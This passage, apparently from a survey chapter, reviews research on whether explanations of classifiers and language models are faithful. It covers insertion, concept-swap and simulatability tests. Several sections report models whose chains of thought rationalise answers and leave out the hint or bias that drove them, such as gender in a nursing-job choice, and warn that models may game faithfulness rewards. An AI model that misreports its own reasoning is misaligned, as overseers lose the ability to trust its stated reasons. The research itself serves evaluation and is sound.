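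The results do not clearly show that the explanations are more faithful. In one test, a program located and covered the part of the X-ray that an explanation described, then ran the classifier again. The prediction changed in 91.5% of cases with WeNLEX and in 97.6% with an earlier model trained with a human explanation for every image. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier model explained a classifier of its own. A version of WeNLEX with much more repetitive explanations reached 94.7%, which suggests that the test measures explanation quality poorly. Another test checked whether explanations mentioned the same findings that the classifier predicted. WeNLEX had an F-score of 9.4 out of 100, and the earlier model had 10.4.

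WeNLEX needs far fewer human explanations, which makes it easy to adapt. Rio-Torto and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the clinicians' sentences for people without medical training, then trained a version of WeNLEX that wrote in that style. When they trained the classifier and explainer together, the classifier became slightly more accurate.

### Steering prose with highlights

Another approach is to find the words that influenced a model and use them to guide its explanation. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this with G-TEx, described in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They first train a network only to predict classes, and use its attention weights to pick out important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. They link these in a graph and add a layer that passes information along the links. They then train the extended network to produce both a class and an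 explanation.

To test the explanations, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives into the inputs. If an insertion changed the class, the new explanation should have mentioned the inserted word. These are the failures for a T5 language model on e-SNLI, with pairs of phrases as highlights, and on ComVE, a test of common sense, with single words:

| Task and method | Failures among inputs whose class changed | Failures among all inputs |
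|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, no highlights | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| e-SNLI, highlights listed in the input | 42.9% | 13.2% |
| e-SNLI, G-TEx | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| ComVE, no highlights | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| ComVE, highlights listed in the input | 93.3% | 68.9% |
| ComVE, G-TEx | 90.5% | 57.5% |

The explanations became better at mentioning the inserted word on e-SNLI but hardly improved on ComVE. On ComVE, the share of inputs whose class changed (the last column divided by the one before it) fell from about 75% to 64%, so most of the gain came from steadier predictions rather than better explanations. Another limitation is that the highlights come from the first network, and the finished one may rely on different words.

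Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, use highlights to explain a model's doubt. Their method, CLUE, gives a language model a claim and two or three passages of evidence, which may support the claim, refute it or do neither. It measures doubt as entropy,

u = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the three classes. The value is 0 if the model is certain and highest if all three are equally likely. CLUE then uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model connects, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three most important pairs go into the prompt, with an instruction to explain how they affect the model's confidence. A second variant also intervenes in 100 of the model's attention heads, where it sharply reduces the weight of all other words.

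Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations were more likely to mention inserted words that had a larger effect on the model's uncertainty. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had a smaller effect. With CLUE's second variant, the correlation rose to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still very weak. In the best case, the explanations mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had supplied.

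Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of CLUE's two variants. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time, so the result for overall quality is no better than chance. People slightly preferred the variant without the attention changes, although the other variant did better on the correlation test.

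CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence, and a classifier may be wrong without any such conflict. With natural logarithms, the example classifier's entropy is 0.58 for the review about the dull plot, which it classifies correctly even though "dull" counts against "not bad". Its entropy is only 0.37 for "The film is not great", which it gets wrong. An explanation of uncertainty would therefore lead a reader to check the first review rather than the second.

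## Does a model's own explanation show how it decided?

When a language model classifies a review, it can also write an explanation of its decision. This self-explanation seems more trustworthy than an outsider's guess because it comes from the network that made the decision. Sceptics argue that developers train or prompt models to write explanations that sound right, which a writer can do without any access to the computation behind the decision. In their view, a convincing self-explanation is no evidence of how the model decided.

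The example classifier can't write, but an explanation written by someone else shows the problem. "Positive, because the reviewer praises the acting" fits the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad". But the classifier has no feature for "acting", so the word made no difference. The explanation also implies that "The acting is not great" would be negative, but the classifier gives that sentence a score of 2 and labels it positive. Rereading the explanation wouldn't reveal either mistake.

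Sceptics are right that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of how a model decided, but it may still be accurate. Researchers therefore need tests that don't depend on how convincing it sounds. Most of these tests change the input, observe whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation reflects the change.

### Inserted words

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that Yuan and colleagues later used on G-TEx. If inserting a word or short phrase into the input changes the predicted class, the new explanation must mention the insertion to pass.

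One input described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, followed by the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model classified the pair as neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the program changed "suit" to "blue suit", the class became contradiction, and the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation was about the man's height, even though adding "blue" had changed the class.

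The insertions came from a neural network trained to find ones that change the class and from a list of random adjectives and adverbs. Atanasova and colleagues tried them on four versions of T5 trained on human explanations. The versions differed in whether the same network produced both the class and the explanation, and in whether the explanation depended on the predicted class. The table gives the range of results across the four versions.

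| Task | Inputs whose class some insertion changed | Failures among those inputs | Failures among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These percentages are high partly because the program tried four insertions from each source at each of four positions, and counted the input as a failure if any one of them produced a failure. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also found that none of the four versions was consistently more faithful than the others, so the order of decision and explanation had no consistent effect on faithfulness.

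The explanation about praise for the acting would fail this test. "The plot is dull, but the acting is bad" scores −4, and inserting "not" before "bad" makes the score positive, but the explanation doesn't contain "not". However, "praises the acting" could be a paraphrase of "not bad". Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations to look for such paraphrases and found none, so this problem doesn't affect their results. It could matter a great deal for models that paraphrase more freely.

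Another test by the same researchers checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the decision, as sufficiency does for highlights. In the first sentence of one e-SNLI pair, people are talking outside a building. In the second, they are having a chat before going in to work. The model labeled the pair neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." A program turned this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model labeled the first sentence as implying the second, which contradicts its explanation. The test found such failures for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI inputs and 23% to 40% of ComVE inputs, depending on the version of the model.

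### Shifts in probability

A model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that an explanation is informative only if it also leaves out what didn't matter. They also object that the test ignores any insertion that shifts the probabilities without changing the class. Their alternative measures the effect of an insertion as

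shift = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of class y before and after it. Adding "great" to the review about the dull plot raises the probability of the positive class from 0.731 to 0.953, a shift of 0.222, although the class stays the same. The score for a model is the correlation, over many insertions, between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the input no longer helps, because such an explanation mentions every word regardless of its effect.

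The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. These are the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters when it explained after answering:

| Task | Changed decisions whose explanation omitted the word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations were the most faithful by the insertion test, but they were the least faithful by the correlation because they repeated much of the question and so mentioned inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

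Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, then tested 75 models and found that the correlation is biased too, favouring short explanations when few insertions matter. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the class chosen by a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, so mentioning harmless words lowered the model's score more than omitting an important one. The researchers therefore introduced F-AUROC, which compares how often explanations mention words that changed the class with how often they mention words that did not, across several requested explanation lengths. It ranges from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about which words mattered to 1 for perfect ones.

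Larger and more accurate models did better on every measure in this study, but even the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave some clearly unfaithful explanations. One text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. When asked whether the man was outdoors, the model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he might be sweeping inside. After the program changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. It used the same fact to justify two different answers, and its second explanation didn't mention "greyish", the only word that had been added.

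Siegel and colleagues caution that they used ordinary common-sense tasks. An accurate model probably solves these for reasons people would also give, so training it to sound plausible does little harm to faithfulness. The results may not carry over to decisions made for reasons people would disapprove of.

### Influences the model doesn't mention

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) describe the method in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Turpin's team added a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a series of worked examples in which the correct option was always A, or edited the question to lead the model to use a stereotype. The explanation failed if the model changed its answer and its chain of thought left out the influence.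 According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models generally rationalised the answer instead of mentioning the bias.

Reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before answering, do better on this test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models exam questions with such cues. When a cue had influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. In a further experiment, reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, appeared to make explanations less faithful. This supports the sceptics' claim that training for approval is part of the problem.

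Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An explanation that mentions no hint therefore doesn't show that the model received none.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks, for example in cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

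If an explanation doesn't mention a hint, that may still be weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, and can't be expected to report it if so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to a good argument, which then determines the answer. A chain of thought that gave only this argument would be an incomplete account of how the model decided, but not a false one.

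### Changing a concept instead of a word

Explanations usually refer to ideas, such as a candidate's experience, rather than to single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore changed whole concepts in the model's input. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

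To measure such gaps, another language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or different. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the average, over the altered versions, of

Σ P′(y) log (P′(y) / P(y)),

where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability for the altered one. Matton and colleagues also record how often explanations present the concept as a reason. A model's faithfulness is the correlation between the two. They estimated it with a statistical model that pools information across questions:

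| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions per task, the uncertainty is too large for a firm ranking, but individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined and cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. GPT-4o never gave the men's wealth as a reason, though it had an effect of 0.64 on the answers, and always cited the tasks they were performing, which had an effect of only 0.03.

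Matton and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training, which teaches models to refuse questions that could invite prejudice. GPT-3.5 scored higher overall, but its explanations more often left out an actual social bias, which may be worse. A single overall score can't distinguish these two failures.

The explanation that the reviewer praises the acting would also do better on a concept test. Removing the clause about the acting from the example review leaves "The plot is dull", which lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.731 to 0.269, an effect of 0.46 by the formula above. Removing the remark about the plot has an effect of only 0.07. The explanation names the acting and leaves out the plot, so it picks the concept with the larger effect, but it failed the insertion test because it didn't contain "not". The opinion about the acting affected this decision only because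 the reviewer expressed it as "not bad".

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure a model's self-consistency rather than its faithfulness, because they only compare its outputs with one another. One part of a network might produce the answer and another part an explanation that happens to agree with it. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and only examining the model's inner workings could show whether an explanation is faithful.

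Researchers ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed the hint test and the test of whether its answer stays the same when its reasoning is reworded. It always failed when the researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted a mistake. GPT-2 didn't react to the changes, which counts as a pass on some tests and a failure on others.

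Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It calculates the input words' Shapley values for the answer and divides each by the sum of their absolute values. It does the same for each word of the explanation and averages the results. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. For the review about the dull plot, the classifier's contributions are 0.625 for "not", −0.125 for "bad" and −0.25 for "dull". Suppose that a writer's explanation depended half on "acting" and a quarter each on "not" and "bad". The similarity would be 0.30, which correctly indicates that the explanation depends largely on a word the classifier ignored, "acting".

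CC-SHAP needs no altered inputs, but Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it also measures self-consistency. A writer could draw on exactly the right words and still make a false claim about them.

Their objection limits what passing a test can prove. It matters less when an explanation fails, because an explanation that contradicts the model's behaviour is wrong whatever happens inside the network. How much the objection matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. Swapping the genders directly tests whether gender affected a hiring recommendation, but it doesn't directly test how the network combined gender with age.

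Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in a chain of thought. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text describes the decision correctly, and causal faithfulness is whether the decision depends on the text. A chain of thought can influence an answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

### When training improves one measure

The disagreement between tests matters in practice because developers can train a model to do well on one of them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for example, describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. Siegel and colleagues had warned that a model might learn to game such a reward, for instance by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of words their program inserted.

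Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined whether training on one measure improves others. Their framework, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains of thought for each question and scores them with one measure. It then trains the model on the best ones, in some runs with the worst as examples to avoid, and scores the trained model with the other measures. Four of the measures alter the reasoning text:

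| Change to the chain of thought | Response that counts as faithful |
|---|---|
| Cut it off early | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Replace it with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

A fifth measure is CC-SHAP. The last measure alters the model instead of the text, making it unlearn the knowledge used in a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues call this parametric faithfulness, after the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

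Sun and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on one of the four text-based measures improved another of them in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, where chance alone would produce about 36. In 8 of 12 cases, training a model to react to inserted mistakes made it worse at keeping its answer after a rewording. They suggest that these two aims conflict, since one rewards sensitivity to changes in the text and the other rewards stability.

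Training on parametric faithfulness carried over more reliably to the other measures, improving them in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Parametric faithfulness therefore looks like the better training target, although Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is correct. A claim that a model has become "more faithful" is incomplete without the name of the test.

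### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that most tests look for failures and so miss what explanations get right. Tests based on misleading hints also become less useful as models improve, because strong models are less often misled. The study instead measures simulatability. It covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Other language models then predicted each model's decision on a real case that differed in at most two facts, with and without its explanation of the first decision. The result is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

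gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because errors fall from 20% to 14%. Self-explanations produced an average gain for every model, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found a benefit, for human readers as well as for language models. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how the model will behave, whatever its training rewarded. This is strong evidence that they are not empty rationalisations.

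But an explanation could help with prediction merely because it is sensible. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
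| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The self-explanations were better than explanations from other models in every family, even when the other models were stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The advantage can't come entirely from private reasoning text, because Gemma 3 also showed the advantage without writing any.

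The table also supports the sceptics. The other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% as much benefit, although these models had no access to the computation. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on that access. These models may have done so well because different language models tend to decide such cases for similar reasons. That similarity would not help them explain a model with an unusual bias.

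About 5% to 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The omission resembles the one in the nursing example, but such cases were not typical. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words, rather than trying to hide prejudice.

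### Can a model observe its own decision?

The sceptics' case is strongest if models have no access to their own computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about how that process works. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, in which case the model explains a decision it would not otherwise have made.

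Experiments on models' self-knowledge have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests it used information the records didn't contain. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

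A model may not need access to its own internal workings to report on itself accurately. A language model can correctly report its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that another model could infer the setting equally well from the text. Similarly, in the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple program that saw only a numerical form of the input did as well as the model itself.

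Training may create a missing connection between a model's explanations and how it decides. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would respond to altered inputs. The models' behaviour drifted during training while the target explanations stayed fixed, yet the models' own explanations matched the new behaviour better than the targets did. This is hard to explain if the models had only learned to imitate the targets. The result shows that models can have some access to how they decide after special training, but not that they use it when simply asked for their reasons.

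### Prose or self-report?

A model can report on its decisions through scores and suggested edits as well as free prose. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether two records, such as two descriptions of a camera, referred to the same thing. The models also had to score how much each part of the records had contributed to the decision, and to propose changes that would reverse it.

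Across three models, ten datasets and several wordings of the request, these self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the scores did not match the evidence from counterfactual edits. Post-hoc methods, which repeatedly ran the model on altered records, produced significantly more trustworthy explanations. Mayne and colleagues also found that the edits models write themselves are unreliable. In both studies, the models' reports about themselves were poor even though they weren't prose justifications.

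An explanation's format can vary independently of its source, as these explanations of the example review show. The left column gives hypothetical reports from a language model acting as the classifier.

| Format | Reported by the model | Computed by running the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "The reviewer praises the acting." | "Deleting 'not' lowers the score by 5." |
| Word scores | "acting" +3, "not" +1 | "not" +5, "bad" +2, "dull" −1 |
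| Edited input | Delete "acting" to make the review negative | Delete "not" to make the review negative |

All three entries on the left are wrong or misleading about the classifier, and writing the claim as a number doesn't correct it. The entries on the right are accurate, including the prose. This suggests that the errors come mainly from the self-report. However, Teofili and colleagues did not compare scores with prose from the same models, so their study can't rule out that prose also makes a difference.

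Prose makes mistakes in an explanation harder to detect. Anyone can delete the word "acting", run the classifier again and see that the score stays at 1. To test whether "the reviewer praises the acting" was the reason, someone must first decide what results to expect if it was, and the insertion and concept tests gave opposite results for this explanation.

Post-hoc methods don't rely on self-report, but they need many runs of the model, which Teofili and colleagues consider too much computation for large language models. Their compromise, Ellmer, uses the model's own explanation as a guess about where to look in a post-hoc search. The resulting explanations were about as good as those from a full search and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

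## How well each format lets a reader predict the classifier

Simulatability puts rules, highlights and prose explanations on the same scale, because a researcher can show a reader any of them and then ask what the classifier will do with another input. If a reader predicts 60% of the outputs correctly without an explanation and 65% with one, the gain is 5 percentage points.

### A count on the example classifier

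The example classifier has only 16 possible inputs, one for each combination of its four words, so calculating the gain requires no experiment. The calculation assumes a cautious reader who knows that the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad" is positive, and that any score above 0 means positive. This reader assumes nothing else, not even that "great" is praise, and tosses a coin whenever the explanation doesn't determine the class.

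| Explanation | Inputs whose class it settles | Class patterns still possible | Expected accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32,768 | 53.1% | |
| Bare highlight on "not bad" | 1 | 32,768 | 53.1% | 0 |
| One counterfactual edit (delete "not") | 2 | 16,384 | 56.3% | 3.1 |
| Deletion scores with the starting score | 4 | 4,096 | 62.5% | 9.4 |
| Local rule ("not" and "bad") | 4 | 4,096 | 62.5% | 9.4 |
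| Full rule list | 16 | 1 | 100% | 46.9 |

The third column shows the number of ways to divide the 16 inputs between two classes. There are 65,536 at the start, and the number halves each time an input's class is settled.

The local rule lets a reader predict the class for the four combinations that contain both "not" and "bad". The deletion scores (+5 for "not", +2 for "bad", −1 for "dull") also let a reader predict the class for four inputs, the original review and the three versions with one word deleted, because subtracting a word's deletion score from the review's score of 1 gives the score without that word. If the explanation omits the starting score, the reader can predict only the original and the version without "dull", because deleting "dull" raises a score that was already above 0. A bare highlight adds no predictions, but it would be equivalent to the local rule if a legend stated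 that the marked words are enough for the class.

The local rule and the deletion scores would not tie for a larger classifier. With forty words instead of four, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations of present and absent words. A two-word rule without exceptions would still let a reader predict the output for a quarter of them. An edit would still let a reader predict it for only two, and the deletion scores for one more than the number of scored words in the review.

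Where prose belongs in the table depends on what it says. A sentence that reports the deletion scores and the starting score lets the reader predict the classifier's output on the same four inputs as the numbers do, but "the reviewer praises the acting" gives this reader no additional help.

Background knowledge can make the same explanation more useful. Suppose the reader knows that the classifier adds points for "great", "bad", "dull" and the pair "not" with "bad", but doesn't know how many points each is worth. The reader can then work out from the deletion scores that the pair is worth 5 points, "dull" −1 and "bad" −3, which is enough to predict the classifier's output for all eight inputs that don't contain "great".

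Real readers are less cautious, and an explanation can make their predictions worse. Someone who sees that deleting "not" makes the review negative may conclude that the classifier understands negation and predict that it will label "The film is not great" negative, when it labels that sentence positive.

### Why the classifier has to be simple

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about this dependence on background knowledge. They start from the set F of all functions that the reader considers possible. The classifier's output for one input x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give the same output for x₀. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that also fit the explanation.

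The next step is to draw a random sample of inputs and ask which patterns of outputs on it are still possible. An explanation is informative if

P(F_explain allows fewer patterns on the sample than F_predict) > 0.

This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern on some samples is enough. In the count above, the local rule clears it by cutting 32,768 patterns to 4,096. Yet most common explanations fail if the classifier may be arbitrarily complex:

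| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the function is | Informative if the reader knows that the function is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable | Differentiable, with gradients that are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
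| Anchor without exceptions | | A decision tree of any depth |
| Some edit that changes the class | A decision tree of any depth, or continuous | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest edit that changes the class | | A decision tree of any depth, or continuous |

A reported gradient at x₀ doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs on the rest of the sample that was possible before the explanation. Any function that gives the right output for x₀ can be bent around x₀ until its slope there equals the reported gradient. If the bent region is small enough, the outputs on the rest of the sample stay the same.

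Anchors with exceptions fail for a similar reason. In the example classifier, the rule "if 'not', then positive" has a precision of 75%, so it is wrong for two of the eight combinations it covers. The rule doesn't identify those two, so the cautious reader can be certain only of the original review's class. This limit doesn't apply to an anchor without exceptions, which gives the class of every input it covers, or to the nearest edit, since every input closer to the original must have the original class. But search methods such as MiCE can't guarantee that they have found the nearest edit, so in practice readers can't be certain about those closer inputs.

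The negative results still hold when a reader has any finite number of explanations, though the proof for anchors requires that the anchors don't overlap. Günther and colleagues note that people do combine local explanations into a global picture, for example by averaging SHAP values.

The theorems concern tables of numerical data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research. In numerical data, a random sample has zero probability of containing any particular point, so a single edit counts as uninformative. In the example classifier, which has only 16 inputs, one edit tells the reader the output for one more of them. Günther and colleagues also count only what a reader can rule out with certainty, whereas people usually judge what is likely. The theorems cover only local post-hoc explanations, so they don't apply to a complete rule list.

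The researchers advise giving readers information about the classifier's complexity or stability along with the explanation. One of them, Ulrike von Luxburg, is due to present the work on 9 December 2026 in an invited talk in Paris at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the abstract, she questions whether post-hoc explanations of complex models are reliable enough for legal purposes, including any requirements under the European AI Act.

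### An early test with students

Readers bring assumptions to an explanation, and only experiments can show whether those assumptions help. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students first saw 16 inputs with a neural network's predictions and predicted its output for new ones. They then saw the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, they predicted how the network would classify an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

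The design avoided several weaknesses of earlier studies. Students never saw explanations for the inputs they were tested on, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. Half of the network's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true class. Students also had to answer every question, whereas participants in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues could decline. Participants given anchors in that study were nearly always right when they answered, but they often declined.

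These are the gains in points for the two tests combined, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Most similar stored example | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Step-by-step edits to the other class | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

With the two tests combined, only LIME on the income data shows a statistically significant gain. When Hase and Bansal separated the tests, the similar examples also produced a significant gain, of 9.5 points on altered inputs. Two of the 20 comparisons are therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. No format clearly helped with film reviews, but the margins of error are so wide that the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The study is better evidence that such gains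 are hard to measure than that they don't exist.

### A language model as the reader

Language models can make thousands of predictions cheaply, so more recent studies often use them in place of people. Hong and Roth compared six kinds of explanation this way, using question answering rather than classification. The answers were short phrases from a Wikipedia passage, or "NA" if the passage contained no answer.

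The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. One of three models (Llama 3, Mistral or Qwen 2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) answered both questions and explained its first answer. GPT-5-mini then read the first question and answer, with or without the explanation, and predicted the model's second answer. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions from including the explanation, in points. For the last column, DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead.

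| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, read by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Template with that sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Template with the word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Fluent rewrite of the same evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
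| The model's chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

Chain of thought did best with both readers. The advantage of quoted sentences is less certain, since most of it disappeared when DeepSeek-R1 was the reader. Oddly, adding a word to the sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama 3, although the explanation then contained strictly more information. The result evidently depends on how the reader processes an explanation as well as on the explanation itself.

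Hong and Roth conclude that fluency doesn't guarantee simulatability. One of their examples suggests why the rewrites did so poorly. Asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf". The template quoted a whole sentence, which also mentioned a method Woolf invented in 1804, but the rewrite kept only the patent. If the second question had been about 1804, only the template would have helped.

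A fact about 1804 is information about the passage rather than the model, and the prompts that Hong and Roth print do not include the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage may therefore help the reader answer the second question, whichever model is being tested. The result for single words needs the same caution, because "The most important token is 'Arthur'" is almost useless without the passage, whereas a highlight appears in the text itself, with the surrounding words visible.

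### One model's reasoning used to predict another

Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the model by having GPT-5-mini predict one model's answers from another model's chain of thought.

| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from other models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen 2.5) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama 3), 17.4 (Qwen 2.5) |
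| Qwen 2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama 3), 21.8 (Mistral) |

A model's own reasoning always helped most, but its lead was only 0.4 to 5 points. The rest of the gain came from content that another model could supply, such as what the passage contained. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Any careful reader could have given that hint, and it led GPT-5-mini to correctly predict that the model would answer "NA" when asked when the eastern office was founded. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from other models were likewise nearly as useful as self-explanations.

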